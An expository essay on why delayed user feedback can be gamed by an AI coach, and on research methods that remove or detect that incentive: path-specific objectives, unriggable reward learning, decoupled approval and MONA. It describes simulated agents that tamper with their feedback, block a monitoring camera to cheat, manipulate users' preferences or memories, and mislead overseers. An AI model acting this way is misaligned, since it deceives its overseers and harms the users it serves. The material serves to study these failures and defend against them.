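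At the end of each year, agencies also chose when to count people who had finished training but were still unemployed, because they won an award only if the year's employment rate met a set standard. Suppose the standard is 60% and an agency has counted 100 people so far. It can count another 20 who are unemployed now or leave them for next year.

| Employed among the first 100 | Unemployed people to count now | Employment rate for the year |
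|---|---|---|
| 75 | All 20 | 62.5% |
| 66 | 10 | 60.0% |
| 55 | All 20 | 45.8% |

With 75 people employed, the agency can count everyone and still win the award. With 66, it counts as many as it can without falling below 60%. With 55, it has already lost this year's award, so it counts all the bad results before the new year begins. Courty and Marschke found this pattern too. Towards the end of the year, agencies well above or well below the standard ended unemployed trainees' enrolment sooner than those close to it.

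Courty and Marschke conclude that this practice took time and effort away from training. If so, the government could not undo the harm by subtracting a few points from everyone's results. The agencies that did it most also raised their trainees' earnings least. Agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less. Badly run agencies might also be more inclined to manipulate dates, which could explain part of the difference between agencies but wouldn't explain the cuts in June so easily.

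In the early 1990s, the government began to measure employment three months after enrolment ended. This made it harder for agencies to gain by choosing when to end enrolment, and seems to have encouraged them to offer more intensive training. But Courty and Marschke also found signs that agencies responded with "quick fixes" such as transport allowances, which helped people stay employed until the follow-up date. These may have been useful, but they took resources away from training with longer-lasting benefits.

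Measuring at a later date therefore exposes a temporary result only if the agency or the coach can't sustain it until then. If the company measured steps on day 180 and the coach had no contact with the user after day 90, the effect of the charity walk would have worn off, but a coach that stayed in contact could organise another walk. The programme that replaced JTPA measured outcomes after six months, which Courty and Marschke expected to make quick fixes less worthwhile. Koning and Heinrich (2013) found that when contracts came to pay employment services entirely by results, more of the people who were easier to employ found jobs, but their jobs didn't last longer.

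### Choosing whom to count

Agencies could also improve their results by choosing whom to enroll, because JTPA measured how many trainees had jobs afterwards, not how much the training had helped them. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of finding work without training and an 85% chance with it, while another has a 20% chance without it and a 50% chance with it. Training raises the second applicant's chance by six times as much, but enrolling the first gives the agency a better expected employment rate. Economists call it *cream skimming* when agencies favor applicants like the first.

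An agency's preference for people who are nearly ready for work does no harm if those people also benefit most, which Courty and Marschke point out may be the case. Elsewhere in the volume edited by Heckman and colleagues, James Heckman and Jeffrey Smith find that cream skimming played an important part in who entered JTPA, but so did the eligibility rules, people's own choices and whether they had heard of the programme. Koning and Heinrich also found cream skimming, but it had little effect on the results of the services they studied.

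David Dranove and colleagues found that when some US states began publishing report cards on how well hospitals' patients did, hospitals started treating patients who were less ill. The researchers concluded that the overall effect of the report cards was harmful.

The agencies and hospitals knew the rules and could plan around them, but a learning agent wouldn't need to plan. Selecting for high scores could make a habit more common, such as delaying the survey when a user is having a bad week.

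### Users who never come back

The coach can affect which users the company measures without choosing them, because some will leave before the results come in. When users don't answer a survey, companies often treat a return visit as a delayed sign of success. Ren and Ahn (2026) examined this practice in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, using records of 1,136 users of an AI agent that produces business analyses.

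People were more likely to come back within seven days if the agent had failed (79.1%) than if it had succeeded (60.4%). After a failure, 38.6% of users' next sessions repeated the earlier request, compared with 6.4% after a success. An agent rewarded for return visits could therefore have gained by leaving work unfinished. When Ren and Ahn left out the repeated requests, the rates became 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success. They acknowledge that part of this reversal follows from the new definition, and the difference could be due to chance.

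Other users didn't return, so 28.5% of sessions with only one request had no later visit to provide a delayed label. Ren and Ahn warn against counting these sessions as successes, because users whom an agent fails often leave without complaining. The missing results are then worse, on average, than the ones the company sees.

Suppose the coach's survey appears only when a user next opens the app after day 90. Let p be the share of users whom the coach has helped, a the share of those users who return, and b the share of the other users who return. If everyone who returns answers accurately,

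recorded success rate = p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

This equals p only if a and b are the same, or if the coach helped everyone or no one. If helped users are more likely to return, the recorded rate is too high. Here are two versions of the coach, each with 1,000 users.

| | Better coach | Worse coach |
|---|---|---|
| Users helped | 600 | 500 |
| Helped users who return | 480 | 400 |
| Other users who return | 80 | 25 |
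| Recorded success rate | 86% | 94% |
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |

The worse coach helps fewer people but gets the higher score, because it has driven away nearly everyone it failed to help. Both coaches' records are accurate, and none of the users has misjudged anything. Collecting data from more users wouldn't correct the error, because the same kinds of people would still be missing.

The company could count everyone who doesn't return as a failure. The rates would then be 48% and 40%, which ranks the coaches correctly but underestimates both. The recorded rate would be p · a, so a coach could raise it by making the users it had helped more likely to come back. It would get no credit for a user who had made walking a habit and no longer needed the app.

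If the company makes no assumption about the missing users, it knows only that the better coach helped between 48% and 92% of its users and the worse one between 40% and 97.5%. These ranges overlap so much that the company can't tell which coach to keep.

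## Whose preferences should the delayed judgement use when preferences change?

Even if every user answered on day 90 and every step count were accurate, the company could still misread the answers, because users who changed their targets for different reasons can give the same rating. Suppose two users lower their target from 8,000 steps a day to 6,000, and both rate their satisfaction at 8 out of 10. One learned from the coach that her knee needed rest and checked this with a physiotherapist. The other gave up on the higher target after weeks of messages about the stress of ambitious targets.

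Telling the coach to leave people's preferences alone won't work everywhere, because some services exist to change them. A music teacher hopes that a bored pupil will come to love practising, and a therapist hopes that a client will stop wanting to avoid other people. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about tutoring software and therapy chatbots. They compare eight objectives for a system that can change the people it serves. Three are final reward, real-time reward and a one-step horizon. The other five try in different ways to keep the system from choosing the preferences it is judged by.

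### Serving the preferences people start with

*Initial reward* adds up the ratings that the person would give every step with the preferences they had at the start, θ₀:

initial reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), for t from 0 to H − 1

If the coach's score depended on the day-1 user's opinion, the coach would gain nothing by making the day-90 user easier to please. A company could approximate this by learning a user's present preferences, fixing them in a reward model, and training the coach on long simulated conversations scored by that model.

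Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a man called Charlie, who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. They call it *reward lock-in* when a system unnaturally keeps a person's preferences the same. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the best policy under the initial reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance, the system converts him back. Asking him again every few months might not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

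A system can also lock people into their initial preferences by keeping new experiences from them. In another of the paper's examples, a robot helps someone play a cooking game. The player at first enjoys only serving finished soups, but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. Carrying one onion to a pot would raise the team's score, but the player might then start to enjoy carrying onions. A robot that maximised initial reward would block the player's way to the onion. The coach could similarly steer a user away from a dance class because on day 1 the user cared only about running.

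### The reluctant poet

Serving someone's initial preferences can change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to start pursuing this ambition, but once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it.

Under initial reward, the assistant does best by pushing Derek into poetry and keeping him there. On the first day, Derek is ambitious and would approve of every day spent writing, but when he lives through those days he rates each at −10. Unlike Bob, he loses his old preferences, yet the assistant holds him to a life that only those preferences favoured. Initial reward gives no weight to what he learns by trying poetry, so he could never persuade the assistant to let him stop. Some people would still side with his original ambition,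 because he knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway.

The paper's appendix has a similar example that is closer to a health coach's work. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original preferences, his situation improves from −1 to 0. By his new ones, it is worth −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. The 90-day coach could similarly get a user to walk 8,000 steps by making them afraid of what will happen if they walk fewer than 10,000.

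### Preferences the system hasn't touched

*Natural shifts reward* tries to avoid lock-in by using the preferences that the person would have had at each step without the system. Since nobody knows these for certain, it weights each possible set of preferences by its probability under the inaction policy:

natural shifts reward = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues designed for recommender systems uses a similar idea. If Charlie would have begun to doubt his thought patterns in the third month anyway, the chatbot would stop encouraging them then. But if he would never have doubted them without help, it would keep encouraging them, so under this objective he would miss the main benefit of therapy.

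Natural shifts reward doesn't prevent harmful influence either. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition, so the reward also favours pushing him into poetry. In the newsreader example, the reader would have gone on trusting the site without clickbait, so the system values every misleading headline as a trusting reader would. With the earlier numbers, ten misleading headlines score 30 and ten proper news stories score 20, although the reader's own reactions to the misleading headlines add up to only 3.

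A stricter objective, *constrained real-time reward*, has the agent serve people according to their preferences at each step, but allows only policies under which those preferences develop exactly as they would have without the agent. This protects both Derek and the newsreader. It also rules out teaching and therapy, and since a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods, a strict reading would forbid telling users anything that changed their opinion. In most of the paper's examples, the best policy still allowed is to do nothing.

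### Choosing one version of the person, or satisfying them all

Designers could instead treat one set of preferences, θ*, as correct and score every step by it. Carroll and colleagues call this *privileged reward*. The set might be the person's preferences corrected for known biases, or what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, as Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Nobody can ask this better-informed person what they want, so the designers have to guess or impose their own view.

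Designers can't settle the choice with a general rule. Someone might reasonably side with the original Bob, who wants no conspiracy theories, and with the energised Diana, who is glad that her fitness app nudged her to exercise. But Bob's and Diana's ratings are identical, so any rule that uses only the ratings and how they change must treat the two alike and gets at least one of them wrong. Designers could handle two such cases by hand, but a social media feed involves far too many. Even a good choice of θ* doesn't rule out unwanted change, because an assistant that puts the ambitious Derek's preferences first turns him into the unhappy Derek.

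The last objective, *ParetoUD*, avoids choosing between versions. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop), for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the total reward expected by a person with preferences θ. In words, every version of the person that some policy could produce must find the agent's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

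Showing Bob a conspiracy video and nudging Diana both fail this test, because the original Bob and the original Diana would rather be left alone. *Constructive Alignment* objects that doing nothing always passes, and would probably often be the recommendation in practice. The test also gives a veto to versions of the user that the system could create but the user may never become, so a more persuasive system has more possible objectors to satisfy. Suppose the coach could convince a user that exercise is pointless. That version of the user would object to honest coaching, so honest coaching would fail the test even if the coach never tried to convince anyone of this.

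The table gives the best policy under four of these objectives. When several policies tie for best, Carroll and colleagues list the one that seems least desirable.

| Example | Initial preferences | Natural evolution | Ban on influence | Every version accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, not yet a believer | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Derek, the reluctant poet | Push him to write | Push him to write | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
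| The newsreader | Show clickbait | Show clickbait | Show news | Show news |
| Diana, tired | Leave her alone | Leave her alone | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |
| The man who drinks too little | Make him anxious | Make him anxious | Leave him alone | Make him anxious |

The last row shows that unanimous acceptance isn't always cautious. Whichever target the man has, two units of water are closer to it than one, so every version of him accepts the plan. Each version compares only the amounts of water, not being anxious with being calm.

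Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that often do nothing or take a moral position on which kinds of influence are acceptable. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a settled theory of acceptable influence.

### When being glad afterwards is a poor guide

Later approval can mislead even without manipulation. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) begins with a case where later approval seems a good guide. Harman was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work.

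A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child can reason the same way. She knows she would love the child and be glad she had it. Most people would still advise her to wait, even though her later gladness would be reasonable and wouldn't rest on any mistake.

Harman traces the error to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be in a worse position to know or judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so a better-informed future self is like an expert. But preferences also depend on attachments, which change. The mother can reasonably prefer that her child exists while admitting that it would have been better to wait. Before she conceives, she has no attachment to the child, so the preference isn't yet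 reasonable.

The strength of a later feeling doesn't show which choice was better. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, but if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad to have been prudent. In a survey of how glad she was about her choice, she would therefore give the worse choice the higher score.

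Another of Harman's examples is closer to coaching. Someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves. The army would make them tougher and more respectful of authority, and they would come to value the change. Harman argues that expecting to value the change isn't a good reason to join.

She still treats later gladness as usually good evidence, but that evidence can be defeated if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. A user whose coach misstated their starting point has misleading evidence. A user who accepted a much lower target may no longer identify with the ambitious person they used to be, which is much harder to detect.

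Children may be a special case. In a PhilArchive abstract, Kieran Setiya (2014) agrees that people should often affirm an unwise decision to have a child once the child exists, but he attributes this to the moral importance of the child's existence rather than to love or attachment. If he is right, we can learn less about coaches from the example of the young mother, because coaches don't bring anyone into existence. Harman considers a related objection, that she has refuted the principle only for preferences that depend on love. She answers that once a general principle has failed, we have no reason to trust it elsewhere. Her answer puts the burden of proof on defenders of later approval, but it doesn't show how often later approval is misleading in ordinary cases.

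### The case for the later self

The later self still has the advantage of having lived with the result. A pupil who hates piano lessons can't yet know what it is like to play well. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, partly agrees with Parfit that reasons people will have in the future can sometimes carry authority now. Ignoring those future reasons altogether would leave Charlie with the thought patterns he had at the start.

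*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) replies most directly to Harman. It considers decisions that one person makes for another, which is closer to the coach's position than deciding for oneself. It starts from Gerald Dworkin's idea that parents who impose a restriction are betting that their children will eventually see its wisdom. This idea is attractive in practice because parents who can't imagine an experience can still ask people who have had it whether they were glad of it.

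John Rawls gave a counterexample in which a psychiatrist administers a treatment that replaces a patient's philosophical belief and leaves her approving of the treatment. The psychiatrist can explain her future approval only by saying that the treatment will cause it. Howard thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly, since upbringing and education also cause people's values. What matters is whether the patient can now give independent reasons for her approval. This test would help distinguish the two users who lowered their targets, because one can point to her knee and the physiotherapist's advice. The test is a weaker safeguard if the coach also supplied the reasons.

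Sometimes the approval is suspect because the person has few options left. Howard retells a story about an old circus clown whose father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and who blessed his father for it. The clown's gratitude may reflect an *adaptive preference*, in which people come to prefer what they have because they have lost the alternatives. The same doubt applies to a user who is grateful for the coach after losing touch with their walking group.

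Howard therefore proposes predicting how the person would feel under every option. An action has support if they would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably regret the alternative. Harman's evening of work has this support, because she would have regretted watching the film. The clown's father should have left his son's legs alone, because the son would have been glad of that too, and there would be no suspicion that he was making the best of a loss.

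The comparison sometimes doesn't show which option to choose. Harman argues that parents of a deaf baby should choose a cochlear implant, which helps many deaf people perceive speech, although the parents could reasonably be glad of either decision. Howard disputes her assumption that being deaf is worse. Since the child would reasonably be glad either way, Howard concludes that the parents must decide on other grounds. Likewise, if honest coaching and discouragement both leave users content for good reasons, the company can't use contentment to choose between them.

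Howard also separates accepting an outcome from endorsing the decision behind it. If a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and wins, the child can be happy about the money and still think the gamble was wrong. The coach's survey measures only satisfaction with progress, so it wouldn't capture this difference. But Howard is mainly concerned with young children, who can't decide for themselves, whereas a company could ask its adult users in advance which changes they would welcome.

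### Limiting how far a system can move someone

*Constructive Alignment* relies less on finding the right judge and limits the amount of change. Let Δ(t) be the distance at step t between people's average preferences under the system's policy and their average preferences under a baseline policy. The paper proposes two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ, at every step t

B is an *influence budget* for the whole period, and δ is the most influence permitted at any single step.

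Suppose the only preference that matters is the daily step target, in thousands, and users would keep aiming for 8 without the coach. A coach that lowers the target to 6 from the first day adds 2 to the total change every day, or 180 over 90 days. A coach that lowers it only for the last five days adds 10. With a budget of 20, the second coach passes, although it persuaded users just before the survey. The total grows the longer a change lasts, so a useful lesson also uses more of the budget if the user learns it early.

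The single-step limit caps the target's distance from the baseline on any day, so it doesn't control the speed of change as intended. If δ is 2, the target can fall from 8 to 6 overnight, but if δ is 1, it can't reach 6 even over three months of sound medical advice. Limiting speed would require comparing each day with the previous one. Averaging across users can also hide influence. If a coach raised half its users' targets from 8 to 10 and lowered the other half's to 6, the average would stay at 8 and the measured influence would be 0.

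To apply these limits, a company would have to measure preferences as well as behaviour. The paper divides preferences into layers, from passing wants and practical goals to identity and values, and the company would have to infer them all from what people do and say. If it couldn't infer them directly, it could give everyone the same choice and compare what they picked. It would also need a baseline group, perhaps people with a human trainer, and a measure of distance that suits the data. The method of measurement could also affect the results. The paper cites evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the same options. It doesn't set values for B or δ, and it contains no experiment.

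A limit on the size of changes also can't distinguish good changes from bad ones, since both users at the start of this section moved by 2,000 steps. The paper therefore adds other constraints, including one that factual errors behind people's preferences must not grow on average. This would count against a coach that gave false medical advice, but not against one that kept repeating that ambition is stressful. Another constraint limits how dissatisfied people may be when they look back with their final preferences. It has the same weakness as final reward, although the other limits restrict how far the system can have shifted those preferences.

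### Where the positions agree

None of these authors thinks a change in preferences is wrong in itself, or that sincere approval afterwards is enough to justify it. They all judge a change by comparing it with an alternative that didn't happen. Carroll and colleagues use a world in which the agent did nothing, and *Constructive Alignment* uses a baseline suited to the context. Harman considers whether another choice would have been better, and Howard considers how the person would have felt about that other choice. A day-90 survey of the coach's own users doesn't include such a comparison, even if they answer honestly.

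The hardest case is a user who changed without being misled, still has other options, and would have been just as glad to stay the same. Harman and Howard agree that the user's gladness doesn't settle whether the change was right. Peter Baumann (2018, abstract on PhilArchive) argues that when a big decision changes a person's standards for a good life, the options may not be comparable, and there may be no rational choice between them.

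## How can designers remove the incentive, or find out that it was acted on?

A company can try to keep its coach from changing users for the worse without first deciding which changes are good. It can exclude from the coach's reward anything the coach gains by changing the user, and it can check afterwards whether users changed anyway.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes removing an incentive from hiding it. Designers can remove an incentive by restricting what the system can affect, for example by revoking the coach's permission to edit the health record. They can hide it by training the system on a deliberately inaccurate causal model in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of the user. As in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests, a hidden incentive can return if the company later selects versions of the coach by their results.

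### Scoring the coach as if the user had not changed

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe a method that gives an agent no reward for changing *delicate* parts of the world, but still lets it take them into account. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence over it can easily do harm. Their examples include political beliefs, and a user's ambitions would also qualify.

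In a causal influence diagram, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its action to that thing and from there to the reward. The coach's messages reach the survey answer by two routes:

message → steps walked → survey answer

message → user's target → survey answer

A *path-specific objective* keeps the first route and cuts the second. For the coach, it would work like this:

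1. The designers choose a default action, such as sending no message, and estimate what the user's target would be after it.
2. They estimate how much the user would walk after a particular message if the target stayed at that level.
3. They calculate how a user with that target would rate that amount of walking.
4. Training increases the calculated rating instead of the real one.

Let a be the action, ā the default action and Z(a) the delicate state that follows a. Ordinary training increases the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), while a path-specific objective increases that of U(a, Z(ā)). Suppose a user who has given up on a daily target of 8,000 steps rates a 4,000-step day at 8, but would have rated it at 3 with the old target. Under the path-specific objective, the coach gets 3, so it gains nothing from discouraging the user.

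The designers can estimate Z(ā) by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule for how people's targets usually develop, or by assuming the target stays as it is now. The last option resembles the initial reward that would have kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, but it can use the target at the time of each decision instead of the one from day 1. If an injury makes the user give up running in the second month, the coach can adapt.

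Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. When the researchers made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

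They also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where context swapping had failed. They treated readers' interests as delicate but let the recommender benefit from readers' loyalty. Over 100 runs, interests drifted less than under ordinary selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time. Some drift remained because the simulated readers' interests change even when the recommendations are random.

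The method therefore removes an incentive to change people but doesn't prevent side effects. It is safe only if the protected thing is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. A few careless messages might have little effect on one user's ambitions, but they might lead another user to give up if that user was already looking for an excuse.

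Delayed feedback makes the calculation harder. On day 90 the company can survey only the user who received 90 days of messages, but the objective depends on how someone who walked just as much and kept the old target would answer, and that person doesn't exist. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so no A/B test would supply the missing answer. The company would have to simulate it or make further assumptions. Like natural shifts reward, the objective would undervalue coaching that persuades a user with a bad knee to aim lower.

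### Deciding in advance what counts as evidence

Designers can control how the agent learns about the user's preferences instead of protecting those preferences directly. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants a high reward will ask the mother. The child is then choosing the goal while appearing to take advice. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can push what it expects to learn in one direction, as the child's choice of parent does.

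In an *unriggable* process, the expected result is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask. But if the parents would give different answers, the choice of parent determines the goal, so the child still has some influence.

That influence can change what the agent does. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

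An *uninfluenceable* process rules this out by making the goal depend only on facts outside the agent's control. If the parents are certain to agree, for example, asking either of them only reveals an answer that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate the idea with a goal written on a note in an envelope. The agent can't influence the goal if somebody sealed the envelope an hour ago, but it can write the note itself if its goal is whatever the envelope contains an hour from now. Forging a note no longer helps if the goal is defined as whatever the envelope *would* have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

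The coach has three months to influence how the user answers the day-90 survey, but it can't change a goal that the user recorded before meeting it. A third option is to judge the coach against what the user would have wanted after 90 days without a coach, which the company would have to estimate.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on a small grid. The agent could visit the father, who was nearby, or the mother, who was further away, and then collect either money or a stethoscope. Each move reduced its reward by 0.1. They compared an ordinary learner with a *counterfactual* one, which pursued whatever goal the mother would name if asked. The table shows how both scored when judged by the mother's answer.

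| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner made a pointless trip to the mother because only her answer would let it count the money in full. In the second case, it asked nobody, because while it remained officially uncertain it could count the money at half its value, which was still far more than the stethoscope was worth. A coach could similarly benefit from never asking users about goals it expects to be difficult.

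Removing the incentive reduces flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to work out a great deal beforehand. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) notes that some proposed remedies for feedback tampering require Bayesian or counterfactual reasoning that is hard to implement, and that others limit the user's ability to correct a badly specified reward.

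In the coach's case, the company would decide on day 1 what could justify changing the target on day 40. It might accept a physiotherapist's report but not a change of mind during a conversation with the coach. The rule would still be riggable if the coach booked the appointment, because the coach could choose a physiotherapist who usually recommends rest, just as the child chose which parent to ask.

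### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent can interfere with its feedback, and try to remove the incentive to do so. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and sends the other, called the query, to a supervisor, who rates how good that action would be. Training then makes the agent more or less likely to choose the queried action, depending on the rating.

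Suppose the coach can either send a useful message, which the supervisor would rate 5, or change a setting, which the supervisor would rate 1. The change adds 10 to the next rating the company records. If the supervisor rates the action the coach has just taken, the company records 5 for the useful message and 1 + 10 = 11 for changing the setting.

Now suppose the supervisor rates a separately drawn query, and the coach takes each action half the time. The setting adds 10 to half of all ratings, whatever the query was. Useful messages then average 5 + 5 = 10, and tampering averages 1 + 5 = 6. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so useful messages keep their 4-point advantage.

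The researchers tested this in a 3D simulation where agents collect apples. The simulation stored each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could change its score by moving the blocks. The table gives results for the policy-gradient version of the method.

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
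| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that no block could alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is an estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term rewards with approval at each step. The separate query then brought tampering down to the accidental level. In a version based on Q-learning, the separate query reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Each result is an average over only two training runs.

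The proof behind the method assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all queries by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions specifically raise the ratings of actions of the same kind, as persuasion often does. A coach that puts its user in a good mood may raise all the user's ratings about equally, and a separate query would cancel that out. But if the coach argues against ambition, the user rates easy targets higher and hard ones lower, so the coach would still learn to make that argument if the same user answers the queries.

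The method also conflicts with waiting for outcomes. Nobody can observe what would have happened 90 days after a message that the coach never sent, so the supervisor has to predict it. Uesato and colleagues assumed that the approval was accurate. In their simulation, it came from a network they had already trained on the true rewards, and a company with such a network would have little need for the survey.

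### Rewarding a forecast

*Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, makes the forecast the main source of guidance. Sebastian Farquhar developed it with another group of colleagues, and it is the method that kept a model from writing overly easy tests for its own programs. At each step, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward in state s and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training credits the action with nothing that happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to make long-term investments, but only those whose value the overseer recognises.

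A nurse might read a sample of the coach's messages every evening and estimate how each would affect the user's health over the coming year. The nurse could approve a message that annoys the user today. If "4,000 steps is plenty" makes the user easier to satisfy in March, training would not reward the message for that effect.

Farquhar and colleagues tested longer sequences of actions in a simple game. The agent earns a point by pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score with both. With accurate forecasts, the agent delivered one box as intended when it looked one step ahead, but blocked the camera when it looked further. With less accurate forecasts, it had to look further ahead to complete the task, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

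*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when the overseer also has to learn. In the original MONA researchers' data for a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of games, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple learned predictors. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to cheat. The experiment leaves open whether an imperfect overseer can teach a useful agent to behave well.

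The protection also depends on how the overseer makes the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues rank several methods, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies five of them to the coach.

| How the overseer rates today's message | What the coach could learn |
|---|---|
| Would it help if the overseer took over the coaching? | Only strategies the overseer could carry out |
| How useful does it look, given that the coach will continue? | Only strategies whose value the overseer can see |
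| What day-90 score does a prediction market expect? | Discouragement, if traders notice that it raises scores |
| What happens to a simulated user whom the coach goes on coaching? | Any influence that the simulation includes |
| What did the real user say on day 90? | The same as with ordinary reinforcement learning |

This conflicts with the use of simulated hindsight, which made Liang and colleagues' shop assistant more truthful. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight helps against deception within a single step, but they think forecasts, combined with other ways of catching such deception, will be safer for greatly superhuman systems. The disagreement comes partly from the difference between the tasks. The coach acts hundreds of times before the survey, so it has far more opportunity than a shop assistant to influence the person who will answer.

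Relying on the overseer's forecast brings back the problem that delayed feedback was supposed to correct, because the overseer can approve a message that only sounds wise. MONA doesn't prevent flattery or false claims within a single message, so the agent still gains by misleading the overseer. The agent also can't learn from outcomes the overseer didn't foresee. If a walking plan hurts people's knees in a way the nurse didn't expect, the injuries won't affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can also lose good ideas, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a blunder. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes. Assistants such as Dots have since taken on ongoing responsibilities in people's accounts.

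The company could recover some of what it loses by teaching the overseer about outcomes from other sources, such as published trials of walking programmes. But if it retrained the overseer on the day-90 surveys from each generation of coaches, and discouragement had raised those scores, the overseer would learn to predict high scores for discouraging messages and approve them. The next coach would then learn to send them.

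### Goals, instruments and dates outside the agent's control

None of these methods can guarantee that users won't change, and many companies will want to keep a delayed score because it reveals effects they didn't expect. Those companies then need ways to find out how the agent earned a given score.

Designers can record each user's goals at the start to have a fixed standard for later comparison. Health researchers have long known that people's standards change. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards than before, yet said in interviews that the programme was beneficial. The researchers suggested that the participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic had changed, and called this effect a *response shift*.

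*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* lists three forms of response shift. People can apply a different standard to the same scale, give different weight to parts of the concept they are rating, or redefine the concept. A user who answers 8 on day 90 may be satisfied with less walking, care more about avoiding stress, or no longer count walking as part of "progress".

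The 1979 researchers proposed asking people after the programme to rate how they had been before it, so that both ratings would use the same standard. This *then-test* could mislead a company whose agent has influenced people's memories. If the coach told users who had started at 4,000 steps that they had started at 2,500, the then-test would exaggerate their progress. Patients' accounts of the past can change even without such interference. In a study summarised in *Response shifting*, 11 of 65 patients clearly said that some of their then-test answers made their early symptoms look milder than their original answers had.

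The company should therefore collect goals and starting measurements before the coach's first message and store them where the coach can't edit them. "Walk 8,000 steps on five days a week" is a better goal to record than "get fitter" because it leaves less to reinterpret. Users could also list acceptable reasons for changing the goal, such as medical advice.

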